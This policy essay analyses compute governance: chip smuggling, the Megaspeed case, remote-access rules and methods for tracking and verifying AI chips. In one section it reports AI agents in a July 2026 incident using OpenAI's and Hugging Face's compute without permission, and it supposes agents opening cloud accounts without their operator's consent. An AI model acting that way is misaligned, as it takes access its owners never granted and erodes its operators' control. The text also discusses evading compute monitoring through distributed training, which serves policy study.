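These results weaken the claims of the supplier state and of any council in which only the United States and China vote. But they do not show that people want national licensing of compute. Pew asked about the use of AI, not training runs or chips, and about who would regulate well, which is closer to competence than to the right to decide. A person could trust the EU to write sensible rules and still object if it applied them in Brazil. Both surveys came before the hacking incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

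### What would change each side's mind

People who think owners should control their own compute could reasonably accept licensing if official reviews found serious dangers that companies and their auditors had missed, without holding up harmless work for months. Supporters of licensing would change their minds only if a leading company let an outsider halt a valuable run before anything had gone wrong. The companies' own pauses in 2026 do not meet that test.

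The United States could strengthen its case in Malaysia by offering local companies the same exemption as American ones, on the same conditions, and by publishing its grounds for refusing licences. If Malaysia reliably checked who uses its data centres, whichever country's chips they contain, and turned away customers it judged dangerous, the American case would be weaker because an American veto would add little safety.

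Advocates of an international authority have to show that the leading powers would accept decisions that go against them. A treaty that let an outside panel stop an American or Chinese computing run would be good evidence, though neither government has offered one. Those who think national regulators are enough need an example of a government refusing to authorise a profitable run mainly because of the danger to people in other countries.

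## Unauthorised user or rival authority: where the line falls

An unauthorised user of compute evades or ignores a rule, whereas a rival authority denies that the rule-maker had the right to make it and issues permissions of its own that other people accept. A government can prosecute an unauthorised user, such as a smuggler, but it has to bargain with, pressure or tolerate a rival authority, such as another government's licensing office.

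A rival authority must both deny the rule-maker's right and give permission that others act on. A smuggler may sincerely believe that Washington has no business regulating chips in Asia, but no supplier, bank or court treats that opinion as a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, because companies had probably designed or made them with American technology and without a licence. Chinese data centres use the chips anyway and, unlike the smuggler, they depend on suppliers, grid operators and courts that treat this as lawful. China is therefore an effective rival to the United States over compute on its own territory. It is much less of one in Malaysia, where Chinese approval does not enable a data centre to buy more Nvidia chips.

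Under this test, a large enough lawbreaker would eventually count as an authority, and critics might object that this rewards power. But the test measures only de facto authority, which a body can have without any right to anyone's obedience.

Several bodies can pass the test at once, so calling a use "unauthorised" is incomplete without saying by whom. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs officers were told that same month to block the chip. The American conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. A company that used the American permission would therefore have broken a Chinese rule. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales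 in China. Reports in August said Beijing might relent, but TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still found successful shipments highly uncertain.

### Whose permission is missing

#### The owner's

Someone who steals access to a cloud account has permission from neither the account holder nor the provider. In 2018 the security company RedLock found that intruders had entered Tesla's cloud account and were using it to mine cryptocurrency. No government claims a right to permit this, so the case does not involve rival authorities.

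An employee who runs a private job on the employer's cluster is harder to classify, because the employer lets the employee use the machines, though not for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because his job gave him access to the database. By that reasoning, an engineer who trained a private model on chips she had a right to use might lose her job without breaking that law.

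AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, can also exceed their permission. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the models used OpenAI's compute in ways OpenAI had not permitted, and used Hugging Face's systems without any permission from Hugging Face. An agent's instructions rarely list every machine it may use, so its operator may be unsure whether it went too far, but the owner of an outside system knows whether they gave permission. Even if OpenAI had ordered the attack, the use of Hugging Face's machines would still have been unauthorised.

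A subtler case would be an agent that opened and paid for a cloud account without its operator's permission. The provider would have authorised the use, perhaps without knowing that its customer was a machine. Many agents working together could control a lot of compute this way, but they would still be unauthorised users rather than a rival authority, because no owner, court or government accepts an agent's approval as permission for anyone else to use compute.

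#### A state's

Chip smuggling is the largest known category of use without a state's permission. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

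Different labels can apply to a smuggler and to the government that benefits. A trader who lies to Nvidia about a shipment's destination is evading an American rule. If the chips then run openly in Shenzhen with official approval, China is acting as a rival authority, but its approval does not make the trader's lie lawful in the country where it was told.

Singapore is prosecuting deception, so it does not have to prove a breach of American export law or accept that American law governs its companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes 41 charges against a senior executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from a local supplier, Aperia International, between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to Aperia's criminal activity.

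Front companies hide the user's identity from the authority. The sign of a front is that someone conceals a fact that would have changed the authority's decision, so not every intermediary is one. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a DigiTimes report that Aivres helps to buy Nvidia servers for Aolani, a data-centre operator that rents capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aivres is registered in America and has close ties to the Chinese server maker Inspur, and critics have repeatedly accused it of breaking American sanctions. But if every party gave its true name and the law allowed each step, the length of the chain would not make any of them a front.

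A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission but does not need its permission. An unreported run therefore breaches the duty to notify, but it is not unauthorised.

#### A treaty's

No treaty restricts training runs yet. If one did, it would bind states, and a developer who exceeded its limit would normally be breaking the national law that implemented it. If a state joined a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP but never passed such a law, a company there might break no rule by exceeding the cap, even though its government would break the treaty by allowing the run.

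#### No one's

Some uses lack permission only because nobody requires it. For example, the November 2026 rule does not cover a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia. Calling that rental authorised would suggest that an official had considered and approved it.

Officials can influence a deal even when no rule covers it. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November because of American officials' concerns. The new rule did not yet exist, and no law clearly required a permission that Tencent lacked.

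### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* says the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes it as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Its filings show its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's finding that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. ChinaTalk gives a reported figure of at least $7.5 billion.

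Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-east Asia. According to Shilov, the New York Times reported allegations in October 2025 that Megaspeed had either made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have violated American export controls, but most companies regarded renting them out from Malaysia as lawful.

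The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Both departments set out these steps in a joint statement in November 2026 and promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

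On 23 November the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse it by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing relies on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any took place. The listing identifies no chips that reached a forbidden user. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the decision.

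The investigations in Asia concern local law. Global News reports that Singapore is examining possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to The News International. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported its chips. Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that the chips left the country. Malaysia has required permits for such exports only since July 2025, so an earlier shipment could have broken American law without breaking that Malaysian rule.

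The case became a political scandal when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He returned to the post less than two weeks later. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the spying claims. China calls them groundless. The claims are also irrelevant to whether any chips went to China.

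Megaspeed says that it obeys American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. No authority had announced charges against it by early December 2026, so the accusation remains unproven. By claiming to follow American rules, Megaspeed has accepted, at least in public, that those rules apply to it, so it is not a rival authority, whether or not its use was lawful.

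### The same rental before and after November 2026

Until the remote-access rule appeared on 16 November, it was "not illegal" for data centres in Singapore to provide computing power to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to Garekar. The industry had understood the law the same way. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, quotes a Singapore data-centre executive who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best chips lawfully. Some American lawmakers agreed and wanted to change the law. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to access through the cloud.

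A company that trained a speech model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could therefore do the same work in October and December, with the same chips and staff, yet need an American licence only in December. The work was no more dangerous in December, so earlier rentals are poor evidence of bad faith. This does not make the new rule wrong, since legislatures often forbid things that used to be lawful.

BIS disputes part of this history. It announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around "existing restrictions", and it maintains that a Chinese customer using most of a data centre's compute had needed permission since 2023. Even on that view, a customer using a smaller share could rent without permission.

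Overseas data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to a widely repeated estimate. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* takes the estimate from Deutsche Welle, which attributes it to a study that the Institute for Progress published in October 2026. About three-quarters of the overseas capacity is in South-east Asia. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, gives amounts that appear to come from the same study: the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. These amounts work out at 22 and 32 per cent, and rounding could explain the difference from the published shares.

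The often-quoted "nearly a third" is thus a forecast for the end of 2027, made before the rule by an organisation that used the study to call for tighter controls. In its own model, ChinaTalk puts the overseas share at about a fifth in November 2026, or a third (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents) when counting only chips in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. In April it had estimated the share at more than a third of all compute, and it describes its current figures as "illustrative, not gospel". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that smuggling and remote access are the least certain parts of any count. The rented share is large in all these estimates, but they can't establish it to within a few percentage points.

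### A data centre in Johor

Suppose that a Singapore company owns a data centre with 10,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state closest to Singapore. In January 2026 it rented 2,000 of them for three years to an AI developer headquartered in Hangzhou. The location is realistic because, according to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants.

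The customer's chips have an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, above the limit of 12 million, so the November rule applies. The customer uses only 20 per cent of the data centre, so even BIS does not claim that this remote use needed a licence before that rule.

| Party | What it may command | What it can do if others disobey |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | How the site uses land and power; whether the chips may leave the country; what the owner must disclose about customers | Fine the owner, cut off its electricity or close the site |
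| Singapore | How its company declares goods, keeps accounts and deals with suppliers | Prosecute the company and its directors |
| United States | A licence for new chips and, on its own reading of the law, for the customer's continued access | Refuse future chips or put the owner on the Entity List |
| China | What its company may buy and what data it may send abroad; whether people within China's reach may obey the American rule | Punish the customer, or the owner's business in China |
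| Owner | Who may use the machines, within the terms of the contract | Disconnect the customer |
| Customer | What to run, within the contract and the law | Sue the owner or take its business elsewhere |

Malaysia and Singapore both allow the owner to serve the customer, but neither requires it to, so the owner can follow the American rule without disobeying either country. Malaysia has told data centres to comply with the rule. Singapore says it does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. This protects the owner from Singapore's police if it ignores the American rule, but does not help it get more chips.

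The contract creates a more serious conflict. If BIS refuses a licence and the owner disconnects the customer two years early, the customer can sue for its losses. A careful owner would have reserved the right to stop if export law changed. Without that clause, the owner might argue that the contract had become illegal to perform. English common law, from which Singapore's derives, has accepted this defence since the *Ralli Brothers* case of 1920, but only if performance is illegal in the place where it must happen. Here that place is Johor, where the rental is still lawful. The owner could therefore have to pay damages if it disconnects the customer, or lose its chip supply if it continues the rental against US rules.

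Whether the owner needs a licence can also depend on what the customer runs. If the customer used all 2,000 chips only to rank videos for its users, the American exemption for recommender systems would apply, and the owner would need no licence to give it access. The exemption would no longer apply once the customer trained a chatbot on the chips. This matters in practice in Johor, where DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance.

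A data centre's owner might remove a customer without waiting for a government to decide. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites, according to ServerNews, although no court had found any wrongdoing by Megaspeed.

### How such conflicts are settled

A government can pass a blocking law, which forbids people to obey a foreign rule. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against certain American sanctions, and it later led to a dispute much like the one in Johor. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions. Telekom's parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that, under the blocking law, German courts could cancel the termination if Telekom had acted to obey the sanctions, unless keeping the contracts would cause the company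 disproportionate losses, including in the American market.

A company can also raise the defence of foreign compulsion, arguing that one government's orders left it unable to obey another's. An American court accepted this defence in *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), an antitrust case, because Venezuela had forbidden oil companies to supply a particular refiner. The defence requires a real order. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court saw no conflict between American antitrust law and British law, because British law allowed but did not require what London insurers had done, so they could have obeyed both.

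That reasoning would hurt the owner in Johor. Malaysia permits the rental but does not require it, so the owner can satisfy both governments by turning the customer away. The owner could have a defence only if Malaysia ordered it to continue the service, and even then an American court might refuse to apply an antitrust doctrine to export controls. Courts that reason this way will generally favour the prohibition when one state permits what another forbids.

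Governments can also negotiate. In 1996 the United States passed a law that let Americans sue foreign companies for using property that Cuba had confiscated. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, then suspended its complaint in 1997 under an understanding with Washington, and successive presidents kept the lawsuits on hold until 2019. Neither side had to concede the legal point. Chip controls may be open to similar bargains. According to Garekar, President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed blacklisting Megaspeed to avoid a "blowup" with China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes American policy as a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between.

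Dependence on a market often settles a conflict between authorities before courts or diplomats can. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union extended its blocking law to cover them. The French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project. It had explained that American banks were involved in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations.

Chinese technology companies have made a similar calculation. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure in the House of Representatives that ChinaTalk cites. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. China's government denies that the United States may control such chips, but two of the country's largest companies asked for American permission. The applications show only that the companies expected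 no other government's permission to get them the chips, not that they thought the American claim was just.

### Borderline rivals

#### A state outside a treaty

Suppose that India stays out of a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and licenses a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty's members may call the run unauthorised, but the developer has the only government approval that Indian law requires. India is a rival authority if data centres accept its licence, banks finance the project and customers use the model. If India instead had no rule on training runs, it would not have issued a rival permission. Treaty members would face a gap in regulation, which they could try to persuade India to fill.

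A state can also be an unauthorised user. If a treaty member secretly trained a model above the cap, it would be breaking a rule it had accepted. North Korea's nuclear programme shows how a state can move from unauthorised user to rival authority. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country was violating its inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2003 North Korea announced that it had left the treaty, and it then openly claimed a right to build nuclear weapons and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

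#### A province against its federal government

When levels of government disagree, the dispute is usually about which of them holds a power under a constitution that both accept. In Malaysia, the states largely control land, so Johor can refuse land for a data centre that the federal government wants without denying federal authority over trade. Similarly, if California required licences for training runs and the US government claimed to have overridden the requirement, a federal court would decide, and developers would follow its ruling.

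California would become a rival authority only if it lost in federal court, state officials kept issuing licences anyway, and developers still treated those licences as binding. Passing a defiant resolution would not be enough. A company with offices in several other states would have little reason to treat the licences as binding after the ruling.

#### A company large enough to refuse

Large companies sometimes refuse government orders without claiming to be governments. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple accepted the judge's authority but argued that the law did not allow this use of the government's power, and asked the court to withdraw the order. The FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone.

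A cloud company would come closer to being a rival authority if it rejected a licensing law and certified its customers' training runs itself. If insurers, investors and other providers accepted its certificate instead of the official licence, the certificate would have begun to serve as permission. But the company would still need electricity, land and courts to enforce its contracts. A government that controlled these could close its data centres, so the company could probably keep defying the law only if another state protected it. That state would then be the rival authority, and the company would be operating with that state's permission.

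## Can the rules be enforced

A rule that nobody can enforce burdens only the developers who obey it. It also weakens the case for the body that made it. Under Raz's test, a developer has reason to obey a regulator if doing so better protects strangers, but its obedience protects them much less if its competitors can secretly break the rule.

To enforce a rule on compute, an authority has to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing, and be able to act on a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods for doing these things. It rates a method "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it. The table shows the ratings of the main methods and the burden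 each would place on the people under inspection.

| Step | Method | Readiness | Cost to privacy or independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Chip registry | Near-term | Reveals owners and purchases |
| Where the chips are | Location check by signal timing | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Reveals approximate location |
| Who uses them | Customer identity checks | Near-term | Reveals customers, their owners and their plans |
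| What they compute | Sorting jobs by power use and network traffic | Currently deployable with honest customers; near-term with dishonest ones | Reveals patterns of use |
| What they compute | Proof of training | Requires R&D | Low, if the cryptography works |
| What they compute | Operation counter on the chip | Requires R&D | Reveals total computation |
| Acting on a breach | Disconnection by the provider | Currently deployable | Gives the provider power over customers |
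| Acting on a breach | Off-switch in the chip | Requires R&D | Gives whoever controls the switch power over the owner |
| Acting on a breach | Approval by several governments' digital keys | Speculative | Gives foreign governments a say in each run |

The methods available today mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally the least developed. Physical inspection is an exception because it needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

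### Knowing where the chips are

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners and locations from manufacture to destruction. Manufacturers could supply the first entry fairly easily, since fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Later entries would depend on honest reports from owners, so a chip registered in Malaysia could actually be in Shenzhen.

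A location check tests the record. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is less conclusive because a poor connection also causes delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

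In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who worked with two colleagues to compare ways of tracking chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and automatic location methods. They found that only physical inspections and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still says that timing has serious limitations, and he would keep physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

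Location checks reveal little private information, because they show roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says they protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

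#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting diversion of exported advanced AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections work only if they are unannounced. The objection is sound, but the department could address it by requiring unannounced inspections.

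The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this account from MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

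On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. But the announcement does not show that tracking would work against an owner determined to defeat it, which is harder than tracking chips for willing customers.

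The Act had not become law by early December 2026. In November, the Korea Times reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put it in the final version, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass that version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

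### Knowing who uses them

Any compute provider can check its own customers, but an authority needs information from all providers, because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another.

One proposal is for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. They would not have to look at the customer's code or data. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its listed 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so it takes about 7 million chip-hours to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider could send the warning at half that total, 3.5 million chip-hours.

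The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large run and the provider would confirm the notification before releasing the chips. The board, whose views are independent of the United Nations, considers this technically feasible but warns that developers can rent capacity in a country with different rules.

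ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing controls without some system for checking customers, because it cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies are using compute. The argument is convincing for rented chips, because knowing where a chip is does not identify the customer renting it.

Customer checks intrude on privacy more than location checks do. A start-up might have to reveal its investors and plans to a cloud company that sells a competing model. European data protection law may also restrict what a provider can send to American officials. Sastry and colleagues warned that an oppressive government could misuse a registry of chips. A list of everyone who uses the chips would be even more useful to such a government.

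### Knowing what the chips are doing

In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals a provider can see, such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

Even software that is right 95 per cent of the time would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 jobs on a cloud service are training runs and the software is equally accurate for both kinds of job. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. An authority that investigated every alarm would mostly examine the work of innocent customers. It could reduce the number of false alarms by looking only at jobs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

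#### Shavit's scheme

Recognising a training run doesn't show whether it broke a rule. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check this without making the developer hand over its model or data:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the neural network in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing it.
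2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer has to match every snapshot on them to a transcript.
4. The two sides check, by repeating parts of the training on computers they both trust, that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.
5. Chip-producing countries track sales, so that nobody can build up a secret stock of chips that inspectors never sample.

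If the developer cannot account for a snapshot, the inspectors have evidence of a hidden run. The transcripts also show how much computation and what data each declared run used, so governments could enforce rules on either.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a share *p* of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is about:

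1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips took part in an unauthorised run, the share involved, *p*, is 0.01, and inspecting 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of discovery. If only 100 chips took part, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works best against the large runs that most worry governments. The calculation assumes that the log of each chip involved survives and that inspectors can interpret it.

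Nobody has a secure and efficient method for the fourth step, and Shavit presents the scheme as a set of problems for researchers to solve. The scheme could not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features. It also could not stop people from copying a forbidden model once someone had trained it. Shavit excludes personal computers because policing them would require unacceptable surveillance of ordinary people.

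Some newer chips already support confidential computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds it suitable for checks on a single chip but not yet for a run across thousands. The H100 also has counters that record its operations. Nvidia designed them to find faults, so they would be weak evidence against a dishonest owner.

### Acting on a breach

A provider can disconnect a customer immediately, and a government can fine or prosecute the people responsible. A legal guide on Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty for an American export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum would be $200 million. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Most civil violations do not require intent, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake.

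The largest chip-smuggling case so far concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants, who include Supermicro employees, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a company that was sending them on to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The charges were filed in March 2026 and have not yet been tested in court. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also describes a November 2025 indictment over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In a smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

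Companies that export related technology have faced heavy penalties too. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

Prosecution often comes too late to stop the chips from being used. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the charges, which is long enough to train several models. Punishment can still deter other smugglers, and one arrest may expose years of earlier deals.

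American enforcement also depends on a small agency, BIS, which received about $191 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year to cover licensing and enforcement for every product under its control. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls could substitute for enforcement by institutions. Location checks cannot, because they only produce leads that the agency's investigators must follow up. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

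An off-switch would avoid the delay, because a chip would stop or slow down once its digital licence ran out. In one design, the chip would then run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. The objection is mainly political, because a hospital in Brazil that bought such chips would depend on a foreign government's goodwill to keep them running.

### How many chips have got through

Smugglers leave no official statistics, so researchers have to estimate the total from the cases they know about.

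| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | News reports and Chinese online listings |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Extends the CNAS estimate into 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Combines evidence of diversion and of resale |

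CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) estimated from the sellers' claims that they had around 100,000 H100s in stock, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI made two calculations. The first added up known cases of diversion and adjusted for undetected ones, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each sold, giving about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the results are close, but all three estimates in the table share some evidence and assumptions. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent. If nothing else changed, its total would be eight times as large at 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

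Customs records are another way to look for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Researchers tracing individual shipments have documented much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total between 2023 and 2025.

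Whether this record counts as failure depends on the aim. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is a third of China's total but only 3 per cent of the world's. The controls did not keep restricted chips from Chinese developers, but they probably left those developers with fewer chips than an open market would have. A treaty that banned dangerous training runs would need much stricter enforcement, because a small fraction of the smuggled chips could be enough for a forbidden run.

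### If training no longer needs one large site

Satellites and electricity records help enforcers only while developers train models in large data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by spreading hardware across sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule.

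The conclusion is inconvenient for Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because the institute's own draft treaty is among the proposals at risk. It comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller published runs, and the figures are least certain for the largest models. Rahman also considers the extra cost unattractive to developers today, though strict regulation could change that.

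Enforcers could still look for training spread over many sites by counting chips. Such training is less efficient than training in one place, so it takes more hardware, and a registry that covered most of the world's chips would make it difficult to gather enough of them unnoticed. If many chips stopped reporting their locations at once, that would also be a warning. A large operation needs money, suppliers and staff too, and the longer it lasts, the more chances an accountant or employee has to report it. Rahman recommends combining chip registries with rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary intelligence work. These measures could restore a government's ability to detect such training, but they would intrude on privacy more than watching a few hundred large buildings does.

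### Better algorithms and chips from other suppliers

Enforcement also gets harder as algorithms and chips improve. Rahman uses a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, the low end of the range Barnett cites, and a 1.37-fold yearly gain in computation per dollar. Together these gains cut the cost of training a model about fourfold a year. At those rates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.4 million in three years, which many universities could afford.

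Developers can also adapt an existing model to a particular purpose by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. Regulators could hardly keep track of everyone able to do that.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. The paper is right that limiting access to chips cannot permanently restrict any fixed level of AI ability. But the most advanced models still need the most chips, so controls on compute can delay wider access to a dangerous ability, which is useful if governments use the time to prepare defences.

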